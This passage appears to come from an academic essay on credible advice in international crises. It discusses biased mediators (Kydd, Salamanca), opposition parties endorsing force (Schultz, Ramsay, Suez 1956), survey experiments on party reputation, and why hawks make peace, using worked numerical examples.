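Kydd calls the credible mediator biased because she takes a side between the two states, but her preferences differ little from the listener's. A mediator with a bias of 1 and the holder's own cost of war wants exactly what the holder wants. Kydd's result therefore agrees with Letterie and Swank's, in which the best adviser shares the leader's leaning. It also explains one kind of advice against type, in which a hawk in the president's cabinet counsels a concession. She could be as credible as this mediator, but only if she is not much more hawkish than the president. If her bias exceeded the upper bound, she would call every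 opponent irresolute.

It is less clear that honest mediation prevents wars. With the figures above, it does not make conflict less likely, although Kydd concludes from the model that it does. The honest mediator says "irresolute" half the time, which leads to a 20 per cent risk of war, and "resolute" the other half, which leads to a 5 per cent risk. The average is 12.5 per cent, the same as without her. Her warnings prevent as many wars as her reassurances cause, although the holder does slightly better overall.

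The effect depends on what the holder would do without advice. If the challenger's cost of fighting could be as high as 0.7, a holder without advice would offer nothing, and an honest mediator would cut the risk of war from 29 to 21 per cent. If the cost could be no higher than 0.3, a holder without advice would buy off every challenger, and an honest mediator would raise the risk from zero to 3 per cent. An honest adviser can therefore make war less likely when the leader is overconfident, but more likely when the leader is already cautious.

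### Haig and Chernomyrdin

Kydd uses the model to explain why Haig failed in 1982 and Chernomyrdin succeeded in 1999. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, it was the holder and Britain was the challenger. Haig sent Dick Walters to see General Galtieri alone and tell him in Spanish that Britain would fight and that the United States would support it. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Kydd argues that Galtieri had good reason to discount the warning, because Haig, as a friend of Britain, would have given it even if he had thought Britain was bluffing.

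In 1999 Serbia held Kosovo and NATO was the challenger. Serbia had reason to doubt that NATO would invade, because President Clinton had ruled out a ground invasion when the bombing began. The Russians were Serbia's friends, so they could credibly tell Milosevic to take a ground attack seriously. In an earlier version of the article, Kydd adds that NATO wanted a mediator who was biased against it, because only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was resolute. An irresolute state might prefer to keep such a mediator away, but he suggests that it would accept one if refusing made it look weak.

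Stigler (2002), in *A Clear Victory for Air Power*, argues that the threat of continued and heavier bombing was the only military condition needed for Milosevic to give in. He disputes the usual view that Milosevic gave in because he feared an invasion, and argues that the signs of a coming ground operation look credible only in hindsight. If he is right, the Russian warning about an invasion did not decide Milosevic's choice.

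A version of Kydd's explanation could survive this objection, because Chernomyrdin also warned Milosevic about what further bombing would do to the country, and Milosevic could have believed a friend about bombs as easily as about troops. But the Russians also endorsed NATO's terms. Milosevic later said that if he had rejected a proposal backed by Russia, NATO would have used the refusal to justify even heavier bombing. Losing Russia's support would have pushed him to settle even if he had learned nothing new about NATO's plans, and we can't separate that effect from the effect of the warnings with a single case.

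The 1982 case has a similar weakness. Walters told Galtieri what Britain would do, but he also told him what the United States would do, which was a threat as well as a warning. Kydd's model leaves out threats and rewards of this kind. He acknowledges that mediators do many things besides provide information.

Salamanca, in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, objects to another part of Kydd's model, the assumption that the mediator already has evidence about the challenger. Salamanca thinks it more likely that Margaret Thatcher's government convinced Haig that Britain would fight, in which case Haig first had to decide whether to believe Thatcher. Kydd recognises that a state that would bluff to its opponent would also bluff to the mediator, so he assumes that mediators have other sources, such as their own intelligence services.

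Kydd thinks this is one reason good mediators are rare. The ideal mediator favours the listener but knows the other side well, and people who know the other side well often come to sympathise with it. Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge that they would fight, but it made him useless to the Argentines as a mediator. A president may face the same difficulty at home, since the official who knows most about the neighbour could be the one the rest of the cabinet suspects of being too fond of it.

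### Evidence from other conflicts

Kydd cites several statistical studies to support his argument. In one of them, Barbara Walter's study of civil wars, governments and rebels were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator's help. This finding supports the model only weakly, because mediators may choose the conflicts that are easiest to settle, and because it doesn't show whose side the mediators were on.

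He mainly predicts that a mediator can win a concession by warning one side of the other's resolve only if she favours the side she warns. He cites Patrick Regan's finding that conflicts with neutral third-party interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. But an intervention can involve much more than a warning, and a biased one may end a war simply by helping one side win.

A second prediction is that when a biased mediator succeeds, the side she favours makes a larger concession than usual. Christopher Gelpi tested this on crises between 1918 and 1988 mediated by state leaders, and found that a state challenging the status quo did worse when it was the mediator's ally. This is a closer test because it shows the mediator's friends giving way. But Kydd admits that many of these mediators were great powers, which could have bribed or threatened their allies into conceding.

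A later study of civil wars by Isak Svensson separated mediators by the side they favoured. Salamanca reports that mediators biased towards the government were effective, while those biased towards the rebels had no significant effect. In many civil wars, the government has to decide what to concede without knowing how long the rebels are willing to fight. Where that is the case, Svensson's result fits Kydd's argument quite well, because the mediators who succeeded were on the side of the party that had to be persuaded. The result would not support a general claim that bias helps. Salamanca also judges that much of the statistical work on mediator bias has been inconclusive.

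### Other ways to make a mediator honest

Other theorists have reached different conclusions about neutral mediators, partly because they define bias differently. Robert Rauchhaus used a model very similar to Kydd's and found that impartial mediators do better than biased ones. Kydd replied in 2006 that the two models define bias differently, as Salamanca explains. Suppose one state wants the border at kilometre 0, the other wants it at kilometre 100, and the mediator prefers kilometre 70. Rauchhaus would call her impartial, because he counts a mediator as biased only if her ideal lies outside the range between the two states. Kydd would call her biased if she ranks the possible settlements as one of the states does. Up to kilometre 70, she ranks them as the state that wants kilometre 100 does. So some of Rauchhaus's impartial mediators have the kind of preference that makes mediators honest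 in Kydd's model.

Contrary to Kydd, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam found that biased mediators are not effective. In their model, the two sides fight a series of battles and disagree about who will win the next one, and each thinks the other is wrong. A side that blames the disagreement on its opponent's poor judgement has less reason to change its mind when a mediator reports what the opponent thinks. Their result is a reason for caution about hawks by belief, who would still disagree with the president even if nobody doubted anyone's motives.

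Salamanca changes a different assumption. His mediator has no preference about the outcome and can commit in advance to a rule for passing on what she hears. Suppose the president would send 10,000 troops to the border if the neighbour is quiet and 20,000 if it is preparing an attack, and thinks the two equally likely. A dovish foreign minister knows which is true, but he wants the president to send 6,000 in the first case and 14,000 in the second. If the president asks him directly, he will say the neighbour is quiet even if it is preparing an attack, because 10,000 is closer than 20,000 to the 14,000 he wants.

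Now suppose the minister reports in confidence to an official who follows a known rule. If he says "threat", she passes it on. If he says "quiet", she tells the president "quiet" three times in four and "threat" one time in four. A president who hears "threat" now thinks a threat 80 per cent likely and sends 18,000. When the threat is real, that is 4,000 more than the minister wants, and the 10,000 sent after "quiet" is 4,000 less. The official's errors therefore remove his gain from lying, so he can report honestly.

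In Salamanca's model, neutral mediators can be honest, and a biased mediator is one who chooses her rule to benefit either the informant or the decision maker. For most parameter values, this bias doesn't affect how well mediation works. It matters when a temptation to lie is unlikely to arise but the conflict of interest is large. A mediator who favors the informant then passes on nothing, because the information would hurt him, while one who favors the decision maker still succeeds.

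How much this helps a president depends on whether the official will keep to the rule. Kydd's mediator cannot commit to such a rule and says whatever serves her at the time. An intelligence office with fixed reporting procedures is probably closer to Salamanca's case, and an envoy who badly wants a settlement is closer to Kydd's.

Fear of exposure could also keep a mediator honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model and argue that mediators from democracies lose more by deceiving the parties, because their press is more likely to find out. The expected loss need not be very large. With the figures used above, a mediator who wants only peace gains 0.05 by giving a false warning, a sixth of what she would lose in a war. If she expected to lose more than 0.05 through being caught, she would tell the truth and the holder could believe her. A leader therefore has reason to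 trust some doves and neutral advisers who would not be credible under Kydd's original argument, particularly if an inquiry will later have access to the files.

### Surprise and honesty

Kydd points out that Calvert's case for biased advice depends on the advice being surprising, while his own depends on the adviser being honest. Kydd's honest mediator says that the challenger is resolute half the time, so her warning would surprise nobody. It has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so the holder should believe that she is reporting her evidence truthfully but change its estimate only a little. The hawk's rare warning in the previous section had a ratio of 8, but that example assumed she was honest. If she could gain something by preventing this particular war, she might give the same warning even when the file was encouraging, and the ratio would then be lower than 8.

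A president therefore needs different information to judge whether advice is surprising and whether it is honest. The minister's record in earlier disputes shows how rarely she argues for restraint, but the president has to find out separately what she would gain if her advice were taken this time.

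## Opposition parties that endorse the use of force

An opposition party's interest is public, while it can be hard to find out what a minister would gain from having her advice taken. The party wants to replace the government, and a failed foreign policy would help it do so. Schultz argued in 1998 that this makes the party's support for a threat of force unusually believable to the foreign rival, which in his model has to work out whether the government would really fight.

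### How the model works

Levy and Mabe summarise the assumptions in *Politically Motivated Opposition to War*. The government and the opposition know the same things about how a war would go, and both care only about winning office. Voters reward a government for success abroad and punish it for failure. The opposition can't stop a war.

The government decides whether to threaten force, and the opposition then publicly supports or opposes the threat. The rival state hears both parties and either gives way or resists. If it resists, the government must fight or back down. Voters later judge both parties by the outcome.

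Some invented figures show when an opposition party would support a threat of force. If it supports the threat, it loses 2 points in the polls when the policy succeeds, because the government takes most of the credit, and gains 2 when the policy fails. If it opposes the threat, it loses 8 points on success and gains 8 on failure. When it thinks failure has a 30 per cent chance, it expects to lose 0.8 points on average by supporting the threat and 3.2 by opposing it, so it supports. When it thinks failure has a 70 per cent chance, it expects to gain 0.8 points by supporting and 3.2 by opposing, so it opposes. It switches at 50 per cent, so its support shows that it thinks the policy is more likely to succeed than fail.

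Now suppose the president threatens to attack unless the neighbour leaves the valley. The neighbour initially thinks the threat is equally likely to be genuine or a bluff. Suppose the opposition supports 80 per cent of genuine threats but only 10 per cent of bluffs. The opposition's support then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the chance that the threat is genuine from 50 to 89 per cent, while its dissent lowers that chance to 18 per cent.

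Schultz calls the first of these changes the confirmatory effect. He also describes a restraining effect, which works before anyone has made a threat. A president who expects the opposition to expose nine bluffs in ten has less reason to bluff. If the president bluffs half as often, the neighbour thinks a threat is 67 per cent likely to be genuine before the opposition speaks, and the opposition's support raises that to 94 per cent. Schultz concludes that adding an opposition party to the model makes war less likely, because the rival makes fewer mistakes about the government's intentions.

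A parliament that applauds every threat its leader makes has neither effect.

### A leaning that comes from elections

The opposition in this model leans towards restraint only because the government wants force. If the government proposed to give up the valley, the same party might call for an attack. The opposition therefore advises against its leaning whenever it agrees with the government, whether the government proposes force or concession.

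A rival judging an opposition party's endorsement has to study the party's electoral position as well as its philosophy. A party with a long hawkish record can still give a credible endorsement if it would plainly gain from the threat's failure. A pacifist party's endorsement is not credible if the party has secretly agreed to join the government after the crisis, because it no longer gains from that failure. A party's leaning can also change within months, as an election approaches or the government's lead disappears.

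A dovish minister's recommendation to attack helps the president judge whether the attack is wise, whereas the opposition's endorsement shows the neighbour that the opposition expects voters to like the result. The neighbour can infer that the government has a political reason to go through with the attack. But a war can be popular and still be a mistake, so the endorsement should reassure the president much less than it alarms the neighbour.

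### Do rivals give way more often?

In *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, Schultz tested the argument using data on more than 170 countries and roughly 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. He estimates that when a country becomes a democracy, it is a third to a half less likely to start a crisis. When it does start one, its target is about 30 per cent less likely to respond with military action.

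The second finding helps distinguish between two theories about threats made by democracies. In one, elected leaders find war politically riskier than dictators do, so their targets should doubt their threats and resist more often. In the other, democratic politics reveals a government's intentions, so the threats that democracies do make are mostly genuine and targets should resist less often. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform*, compared these predictions using 1,654 disputes between 1816 and 1980. He counted a target as resisting if it threatened, displayed or used force in return.

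| Challenger and target | Chance of resistance, undemocratic challenger | Chance of resistance, democratic challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Major power against major power | 34% | 26% |
| Major power against minor power | 34% | 25% |
| Minor power against major power | 42% | 33% |
| Minor power against minor power | 43% | 34% |

These predictions are for neighbouring states with no alliance, where the target is undemocratic and the challenger wants it to change a policy. Becoming a democracy reduces resistance about as much as becoming a major power does.

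The result depends on leaving out disputes during the two world wars; including them makes the estimated effect smaller and no longer statistically significant. Another possible explanation is that democracies may target states that were likely to give way anyway. When Schultz accounted for each target country's general tendency to resist, the estimated effect weakened, but not by a statistically significant amount. He accepts that he cannot rule this explanation out.

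More importantly, these tests compare democracies with other states and don't record what any opposition party said, so they don't test the model directly. The results would look the same if democracies' threats were credible simply because voters punish leaders who back down, as Fearon has argued. The averages also combine threats that the opposition endorsed with threats that it attacked, which should have opposite effects under the model.

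Schultz ran a smaller but more direct test, using 56 cases in which a state tried to deter an attack on a country it valued. Democratic defenders generally did better than others, especially when all the major opposition parties supported the threat. The model predicts this pattern, but it could also appear if rivals ignored oppositions entirely, because an opposition that thinks ahead will endorse the threats it expects to work.

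### Can costless words do the same work?

In Schultz's model, the opposition's statement commits it to a position that voters will later reward or punish. Some evidence suggests that such positions do hurt politicians. Schultz cites a 1996 newspaper report in which Senator Sam Nunn blamed his opposition to the 1991 Gulf War for ruining his chances of the presidency. Ramsay objects that the model assumes this penalty instead of explaining it. An opposition party has no troops to mobilise, and what it says about a war is cheap talk.

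In his own model, the opposition knows how competent the leader would be in a war and publicly endorses the leader or declines to, with no direct penalty for either choice. The rival then offers a share of whatever is in dispute, the leader accepts it or fights, and the voters choose between the two parties. Voters want a competent leader, and the rival offers more to a competent leader because that leader is more willing to fight.

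When an opposition party endorses the use of force, it wins its country a better offer from the rival but loses votes. It has to choose between the two because both the voters and the rival are listening. If only the voters were listening, the party would always criticise, and if only the rival were listening, a patriotic party would always endorse. In either case the audience could not believe the party, because it would say the same thing whatever it thought of the war.

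A simplified version, set in the valley, shows how this can make the opposition honest. Suppose the votes gained by criticising the leader are worth 3 to the opposition. If the leader is weak and would accept a poor settlement, criticism leads the neighbour to offer less, and the country loses 2. If the leader is strong and would refuse a poor settlement, criticism misleads the neighbour into making an offer that starts a war, and the country loses 6. An opposition that cares about both votes and the country will criticise the weak leader, since 3 is more than 2, and endorse the strong one, since 3 is less than 6. Both audiences can therefore believe what it says.

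The opposition would criticise every leader if the votes were worth 7 and endorse every leader if they were worth 1. Ramsay finds the same pattern in the full model, where the opposition can influence events only when it cares a good deal about both the election and the dispute. In one of his examples, where the opposition cares equally about the two, the rival offers 33 per cent of the prize to an endorsed leader and 18 per cent to an unendorsed one.

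Ramsay disagrees most sharply with Schultz here, because Schultz's opposition party can be believed even if it only wants office. They differ over how voters think. If voters remember which side a party took and judge it by the result, ambition alone can keep the party honest. If they care only about how competent the leader is, the party also needs some concern for the country. Ramsay's version demands more of a rival state, which has to judge how patriotic an ambitious politician is.

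### Suez, 1956

In the summer of 1956, the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal, which carried two-thirds of Europe's oil from the Gulf. Britain's Conservative prime minister, Anthony Eden, prepared to use force. The Labour opposition, led by Hugh Gaitskell, agreed that Egypt had violated British rights but opposed military action. Ramsay sees both principle and opportunism in Labour's position, since the party had a strong pacifist wing but also saw a chance to bring the government down. Between early August and mid-September, the share of the public who thought the government was handling the crisis well fell from 43.5 to 25 per cent.

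Cairo Radio relayed all of Gaitskell's speeches except the first, as the Marquess of Salisbury later complained in the House of Lords. Egyptian delegates quoted him at the United Nations. In September the former American secretary of state Dean Acheson said that Nasser could no longer take the use of force seriously now that both Labour and the American government had spoken against it. According to Ramsay, reports of Eden's political trouble and failing health helped make Nasser more relaxed and less willing to compromise.

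Britain and France then invaded, so anyone who had taken Labour's dissent as proof that Eden was bluffing was wrong. The dissent was a better guide to whether Britain could sustain the policy, and by April 1957 Egypt had reopened the canal and controlled it completely.

Labour was only part of what encouraged Nasser. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, opposed the British position and used the division in Parliament to justify this. Gaitskell thought the Americans had underestimated how firmly the British felt. The case shows a foreign government using an opposition's words, but American policy would have encouraged Nasser even if Labour had kept quiet.

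The 1956 Suez crisis is one of four British cases in which Schultz finds ministers worrying that the opposition would make a threat hard to believe. The others are the crisis with South Africa in 1899, the German remilitarisation of the Rhineland in 1936 and Rhodesia's bid for independence in 1965. War followed in both 1899 and 1956. So dissent may well make governments cautious, but a rival that relies on it to prevent war takes a serious risk.

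### Endorsing out of fear

The American wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq all began with wide support in Congress, but the adversaries did not give way. One explanation is that opposition parties often endorse force for fear of looking unpatriotic, since voters tend to rally round their leaders when a crisis starts. If the opposition always endorses force, the rival learns nothing from its support.

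The polling figures above show how easily this could spoil the signal. Suppose the party now loses an extra 5 points by opposing the threat, whether or not the policy succeeds. It will then oppose the threat only if it thinks failure is more than about 92 per cent likely, compared with 50 per cent before. If the extra loss is 6 points or more, it will never oppose the threat.

According to Levy and Mabe, Schultz replies that such rallies are usually short, and smaller when the opposition refuses to join. A party that looks ahead to the next election should care more about how voters will feel after the war. Levy and Mabe are not convinced, because democratic leaders have notoriously short time horizons. They also point out that if dissent can shrink a rally, an opposition has a reason to resist even a war it expects to be popular.

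The reply is probably strongest well before an election. An endorsement given weeks before the election, when the public is already demanding action, deserves little weight. Dissent then is much more revealing, because the party is giving up votes it could have kept by staying silent.

Patriotism can do harm in another way. In *Crisis bargaining, domestic opposition, and tragic wars*, Arena (2015) models an opposition that wants both office and what is good for the country. Arena finds that the opposition's concern for the country causes the most tragic outcomes, because the opposition may choose not to argue for peace.

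### Oppositions that can stop a war

The opposition in Schultz's model can only comment, but Thomas Jefferson's Republicans could do more in 1798, when President John Adams and his Federalist party wanted war with France. Levy and Mabe relate that the Republicans expected the war to be popular and feared that the Federalists would use it to suppress dissent and keep them out of power. Adams had written a declaration of war but never sent it to Congress, because he thought the Republicans had the strength to defeat it. The United States and France fought only a limited naval conflict, known as the Quasi-War.

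Shea, Teo and Levy (2014) built a formal model around this case in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*. In the model, the opposition controls some political resources and uses them for partisan ends, so it can limit what the government does as well as reveal what the government intends.

Under Schultz's assumptions, French ministers who heard the Republicans dissent would have inferred that a war would go badly for Adams. In fact the Republicans feared that it would go well for him. The French would still have been right to expect no declaration of war, but the reason was opposition in Congress, and they would have been badly wrong if Adams had found a way round it. The Federalists opposed war with Britain in 1812 but lacked the votes to block it, and the country went to war. A rival therefore has to consider whether an opposition party has the votes to stop a war, as well as what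 it says.

An opposition party's endorsement of a threat is more credible when the party could have stopped the war and expects to suffer if the government wins it. Such a party has two reasons to say no, so the rival state should take its support very seriously.

An opposition party's endorsement is informative only if the party knows what it is endorsing. In 1982 Israel's Likud government wanted a large invasion of Lebanon, but the leaders of the opposition Labor party refused to support it. They gave qualified backing to a smaller operation reaching 25 miles into the country. Four days into the war, the government sent its forces past that line towards Beirut. Levy and Mabe think Labor probably would not have supported even the smaller operation if it had known the real plan. Labor's endorsement was sincere, but it carried no information about the larger war because the government had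 hidden that plan from the party.

### What voters make of the party's name

An opposition's stance could also change how much each choice hurts a leader politically at home. Trager and Vavreck measured this in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, using survey experiments on about 10,400 Americans in 2006 and 2,500 in 2008. Each person read about a foreign army massing on the border of a smaller country, then rated how the president had handled it. Trager and Vavreck varied the president's party, what the president had said and done, and whether the other party in Congress supported or criticised the policy.

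In the 2008 experiment, 35 per cent approved of a president who stayed out from the start, and 24 per cent approved of one who promised to protect the smaller country and then did nothing. The gap between these figures is the audience cost, the approval a leader loses by making a threat and not carrying it out. A president who kept the promise but lost the war, with more than 4,000 American soldiers killed, had 40 per cent approval. An explicit threat can therefore commit a president without help from the opposition.

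Party had little effect on the audience cost, but it did affect how people judged a president for fighting or for staying out. The table gives approval ratings from the same experiment, averaged across won and lost wars.

| President | Opposition in Congress | Approval if the president stays out | Approval if the president fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Democrats support | 27% | 51% |
| Republican | Democrats criticise | 41% | 40% |
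| Democrat | Republicans support | 43% | 48% |
| Democrat | Republicans criticise | 33% | 53% |

A Republican president gains 24 points by fighting instead of staying out when Democrats support the war, but the gain disappears when they criticize it. This fits the idea that an opposition's endorsement makes a threat more credible. Trager and Vavreck attribute the result to the Democrats' reputation as the more dovish party, which makes their support for a war more convincing to voters.

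The pattern is reversed for a Democratic president. Republican support makes staying out more acceptable, for the same reason that people credit hawks who make peace, while a Democratic president whom Republicans criticise gains 20 points by fighting. These respondents took a party's reputation for hawkishness into account, whereas voters in Schultz's model judge parties only by results.

The whole table is based on fewer than 550 respondents, so the individual percentages are rough. The contrast is statistically significant for Republican presidents, but for Democratic presidents it is significant only in the disapproval ratings. The respondents were also Americans answering during the Iraq war, which a Republican president had started. Even so, a foreign government that took Republican attacks on a Democratic president as a sign of weakness could be provoking a leader who has more to gain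 from fighting than from holding back.

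## Hawks who make peace: Nixon in China and the tests of the idea

In Trager and Vavreck's surveys, a Democratic president who stayed out of a war gained approval when Republicans in Congress agreed. A hawkish leader who chooses peace needs such support less, because voters already know he dislikes concessions. The usual example is Richard Nixon, the anti-communist president who travelled to Beijing in 1972 to meet Mao Zedong. The leader in such cases is in the same position as the defence minister in the valley example, because he has the intelligence reports and the public must decide whether to believe him.

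### What voters have to guess

*When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1995) turns the saying into a model. Voters in the model don't know the circumstances abroad, and they don't know exactly what the governing party wants, because its factions gain and lose influence out of public view. If the government proposes giving up territory, voters have to guess whether the enemy is now ready for peace or the party has become softer.

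Policy is a point x on a line, and higher numbers are more hawkish. A voter's payoff is −|x − (c + γ)|, so it falls as policy moves away from the voter's ideal, c + γ. The voter's taste is c, and γ (gamma) stands for circumstances, which shift everybody's ideal by the same amount. When γ is low, giving up land would do a lot to bring peace, so even hawks want to give up more than usual. A party in office gets h − |x − (c + ε + γ)|, where c is now the party's known taste, h is the value of holding office and ε (epsilon) is a hidden shift in what the party wants. The government sees γ and ε, but voters see only the proposal.

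The simplest version is a referendum in which voters know the leader's taste and only γ is hidden. Suppose 0 means keeping the present border, −4 means giving up a province in return for peace, and 4 means seizing another province. The typical voter has a taste of 0, a dovish leader has −3, and a hawkish leader has 3. Each leader proposes the option closest to his or her own ideal, and the border stays where it is unless voters approve the proposal. These figures are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.

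| Circumstances | Chance | Voter's ideal | Dove's ideal and proposal | Hawk's ideal and proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concession would buy lasting peace | 20% | −6 | −9, give up a province | −3, give up a province |
| Nothing unusual | 60% | 0 | −3, give up a province | 3, seize a province |
| More land would make the country safer | 20% | 6 | 3, seize a province | 9, seize a province |

The dove proposes the concession in 80 cases out of 100, but it is right for the circumstances in only 20 of those 80. The voter gains 4 from a concession that is right and loses 4 from one that is wrong, so she approves it only if the chance that it is right is at least 50 per cent. When the dove proposes it, that chance is 25 per cent, and she rejects it. The hawk proposes the same concession only when it is right, so she approves it. The likelihood ratio is 1.3 for the dove's proposal and infinite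 for the hawk's.

In 20 cases out of 100, the dove is right about the concession, but the country loses the peace because the cautious voter discounts advice she would also have given in ordinary times.

Small changes in the figures remove the hawk's advantage. A leader with a taste of 5 would never propose the concession, because even when circumstances most favour it his ideal is −1, which is closer to the present border. A mild dove with a taste of −1 would leave the border alone in ordinary times, so voters could trust her proposal as much as the hawk's. If concessions were right 40 per cent of the time and ordinary times made up only 20 per cent, two-thirds of the dove's proposals would be right and voters would approve them. The saying about Nixon therefore holds only if the hawk is not too extreme, the dove is fairly extreme, and the policy is seldom a good idea.

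Cukierman and Tommasi note how similar this is to Calvert's result about biased advice.

### Why the largest concessions come from hawks

Their other version replaces the referendum with an election. The incumbent announces a policy before the vote and must carry it out if he wins, while a challenger who wins can choose a policy afterwards. The incumbent chooses the policy x that maximizes P(x) × (h − |x − (c + ε + γ)|), where P(x) is his chance of winning with that policy.

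A hawkish incumbent who announces a more dovish policy than usual wins votes by moving towards the typical voter. But he also leads voters to think that circumstances favour concessions. They then want a more dovish policy, which makes the dovish challenger more attractive. Which effect is larger depends on how voters explain the change.

In equilibrium, the incumbent's announcement moves half as far as the sum of γ and ε. If the announcement is one unit more dovish than expected, voters infer that the sum has moved by two units. Suppose the variance of the party's hidden taste is three times that of circumstances. Voters then attribute a quarter of the two units to circumstances, so their ideal policy moves by half a unit. The incumbent's policy has moved by one unit, which brings him half a unit closer to them. If the variance of circumstances were instead three times that of the party's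 hidden taste, the voters' ideal would move by one and a half units, and he would be half a unit further away.

The popular saying leaves out the risk that a hawk who completely convinces voters that peace is within reach may persuade them to elect a dove, who would go further. The hawk gains votes only if they think his party may have changed, as well as the world.

Comparing the parties requires multiplying how often each would announce a policy by how often it would then win. The figures in the table are again invented. A small concession in it could be a few border villages, and a large one could be a whole province.

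| | Dove announces it | Dove then wins | Dove carries it out | Hawk announces it | Hawk then wins | Hawk carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small concession | 30% | 50% | 15% | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Large concession | 4% | 10% | 0.4% | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |

Doves want to make both small and large concessions more often than hawks do. But a dove who offers a large one moves away from the typical voter and usually loses, while a hawk who offers one moves towards that voter. Small concessions are therefore more likely under a dove and large ones under a hawk. Cukierman and Tommasi find that once a concession is large enough, only the hawks can win by offering it. Where either party could win, this reversal of roles is more likely if the parties have similar positions, care a great deal about holding office and know fairly well where the typical voter stands.

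In the table, doves carry out more than twice as many concessions overall as hawks, so none of this means that hawks make peace more often.

### Begin, Sadat and Nixon

The model applies when a policy change is large and rare, the government knows more than the public, the leader needs public approval, and people must judge the policy before they see its results. The case of Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, fits these conditions best. After ten years of opposing any exchange of land for peace, he agreed to return the whole Sinai Peninsula to Egypt.

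Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, cites a history of the negotiations that describes Israelis reasoning much as the model predicts. They thought that if a man with Begin's beliefs had accepted such concessions, there must be no alternative. Public support for the Camp David accords of 1978 stood at 75 per cent just before parliament voted on them. But Israelis had also watched the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, fly to Jerusalem and address their parliament. His visit was strong evidence about Egypt's intentions, so Begin's record can't explain all of the support that followed.

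Cukierman and Tommasi count Sadat as another hawk who made peace, because he had led a fairly effective military campaign against Israel in 1973. Goldfien classes him as a dove. Goldfien looks at what leaders believed before and soon after taking office, to avoid judging them by the peace they later made. At the funeral of his predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser, Sadat told the American representative that "all I want is peace", and within months he had surprised two American diplomats with a detailed proposal for an accord.

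Whatever his leaning, Sadat is a poor example of this model, because he didn't need public approval. Security men broke up student protests against his trip to Jerusalem, and he carried on when several foreign ministers and other senior aides resigned.

Nixon does not fit the idea easily either. Cukierman and Tommasi admit that including him means "stretching the application". He gave up no land by going to Beijing and did not need a vote to approve the trip, so the public could judge him only at the election in November 1972.

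There are also cases in economic policy. Carlos Menem brought market reforms to Argentina as the leader of the Peronists, a party long associated with protectionism. In a set of 13 countries that other researchers had studied, right-wing governments carried out the market reforms in only three, and two of those were military dictatorships. The model would predict this pattern for democracies. But the count includes only reforms that happened, and comparing left-wing and right-wing governments' chances of success would also require knowing how many of each tried and failed.

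In the published version of *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) conclude that credibility depends on the combination of policymaker and policy. Begin could be highly credible when he proposed to leave Sinai and much less so when he proposed to stay.

### Is the policy sound, or is the leader moderate?

Voters may also reward a hawk for making peace even if they learn nothing about the enemy from his decision. In *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005), Schultz argues that hawks have political and strategic advantages in ending a rivalry. The political advantage, as Goldfien summarises it, is that the leader of a hawkish party moves towards the median voter by pursuing diplomacy. A hawk may also find it easier to deal with a rival that is tempted to cheat, because the rival can expect him to return to confrontation if it does.

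Hawks may still decline to use these advantages. Suppose a hawk values peace at 2, loses 6 if the rival accepts his concessions and then cheats, and gains 1 in votes by moving to the centre. He will make an offer only if he thinks the chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. A dove who values peace at 6, loses 2 if the rival cheats, and loses 1 in votes for looking soft will make an offer if she thinks the chance is above 37.5 per cent. If both think the chance is 50 per cent, only the dove will make an offer, even though voters would trust the hawk and distrust her.

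In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test how voters react to rapprochement, the improvement of working relations between rivals. They found that hawks have a domestic political advantage in starting it. People had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to regard a hawk who did so as a moderate.

These are separate conclusions, one about the world and one about the leader, and accepting one partly weakens the case for the other. In the referendum example, a concession is right in 20 per cent of cases. Suppose voters think there is an 80 per cent chance that a leader with a hawkish reputation is a real hawk, who proposes the concession only when it is right, and a 20 per cent chance that he is secretly a dove, who proposes it in 80 per cent of cases. In 100 such situations, the real hawk makes 16 proposals,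 all of them right, and the secret dove also makes 16, of which only 4 are right. Hearing the proposal therefore raises voters' estimate of the chance that the concession is right from 20 to 62.5 per cent, and of the chance that the leader is a secret dove from 20 to 50 per cent.

In this example they would still approve the concession. If they had initially thought there was a 40 per cent chance that he was a secret dove, the chance that the concession was right would reach only 45 per cent, and they would reject it. People learn less about the enemy from a reversal the more readily they attribute it to the leader's moderation.

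A politician can benefit from both conclusions, and a hawk might even make peace mainly to look moderate. A president listening to a hawkish minister wants to know whether the neighbour would fight, and has less use for learning that the minister is more moderate than she seemed.

Mattes and Weeks also found that the hawk keeps his advantage whether the effort succeeds or fails. After a failure, voters may think he took a reasonable risk given what he knew, or they may simply like having a moderate leader. The finding fits either explanation, but it shows that a hawk's protection at home lasts beyond the first announcement.

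### What a dove has to pay

Doves do sometimes win approval for agreements with rivals, which is surprising given the referendum example. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) therefore ask what a dove has to give up to win it. They study nuclear arms treaties, which need the support of two-thirds of the United States Senate.

In their model, a country spends a share m of its resources on its military and its rival spends f. A politician's payoff is (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f). The first term is what remains for other uses. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, multiplied by the weight g that the politician gives it, which is high for hawks.

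Suppose each state spends 10 per cent, and a treaty would require both to cut this to 5 per cent. The rival might keep its promise or go on spending 10 per cent. With three invented weights, the formula gives these payoffs.

| | Weight (g) | No treaty | Both sides cut | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.225 | 1.013 | 1.063 | 1.025 |
| Senator with the deciding vote | 0.4 | 1.100 | 1.150 | 1.083 |
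| Hawkish president | 0.9 | 1.350 | 1.400 | 1.250 |

The senator, the hawk and the dove all prefer the treaty if the rival will comply. If the rival will cheat, the senator and the hawk would rather have no treaty, but the dove still wants one because she thinks her own country spends too much. The senator can therefore infer from a hawk's signature that the treaty is safe, but learns nothing from a dove's.

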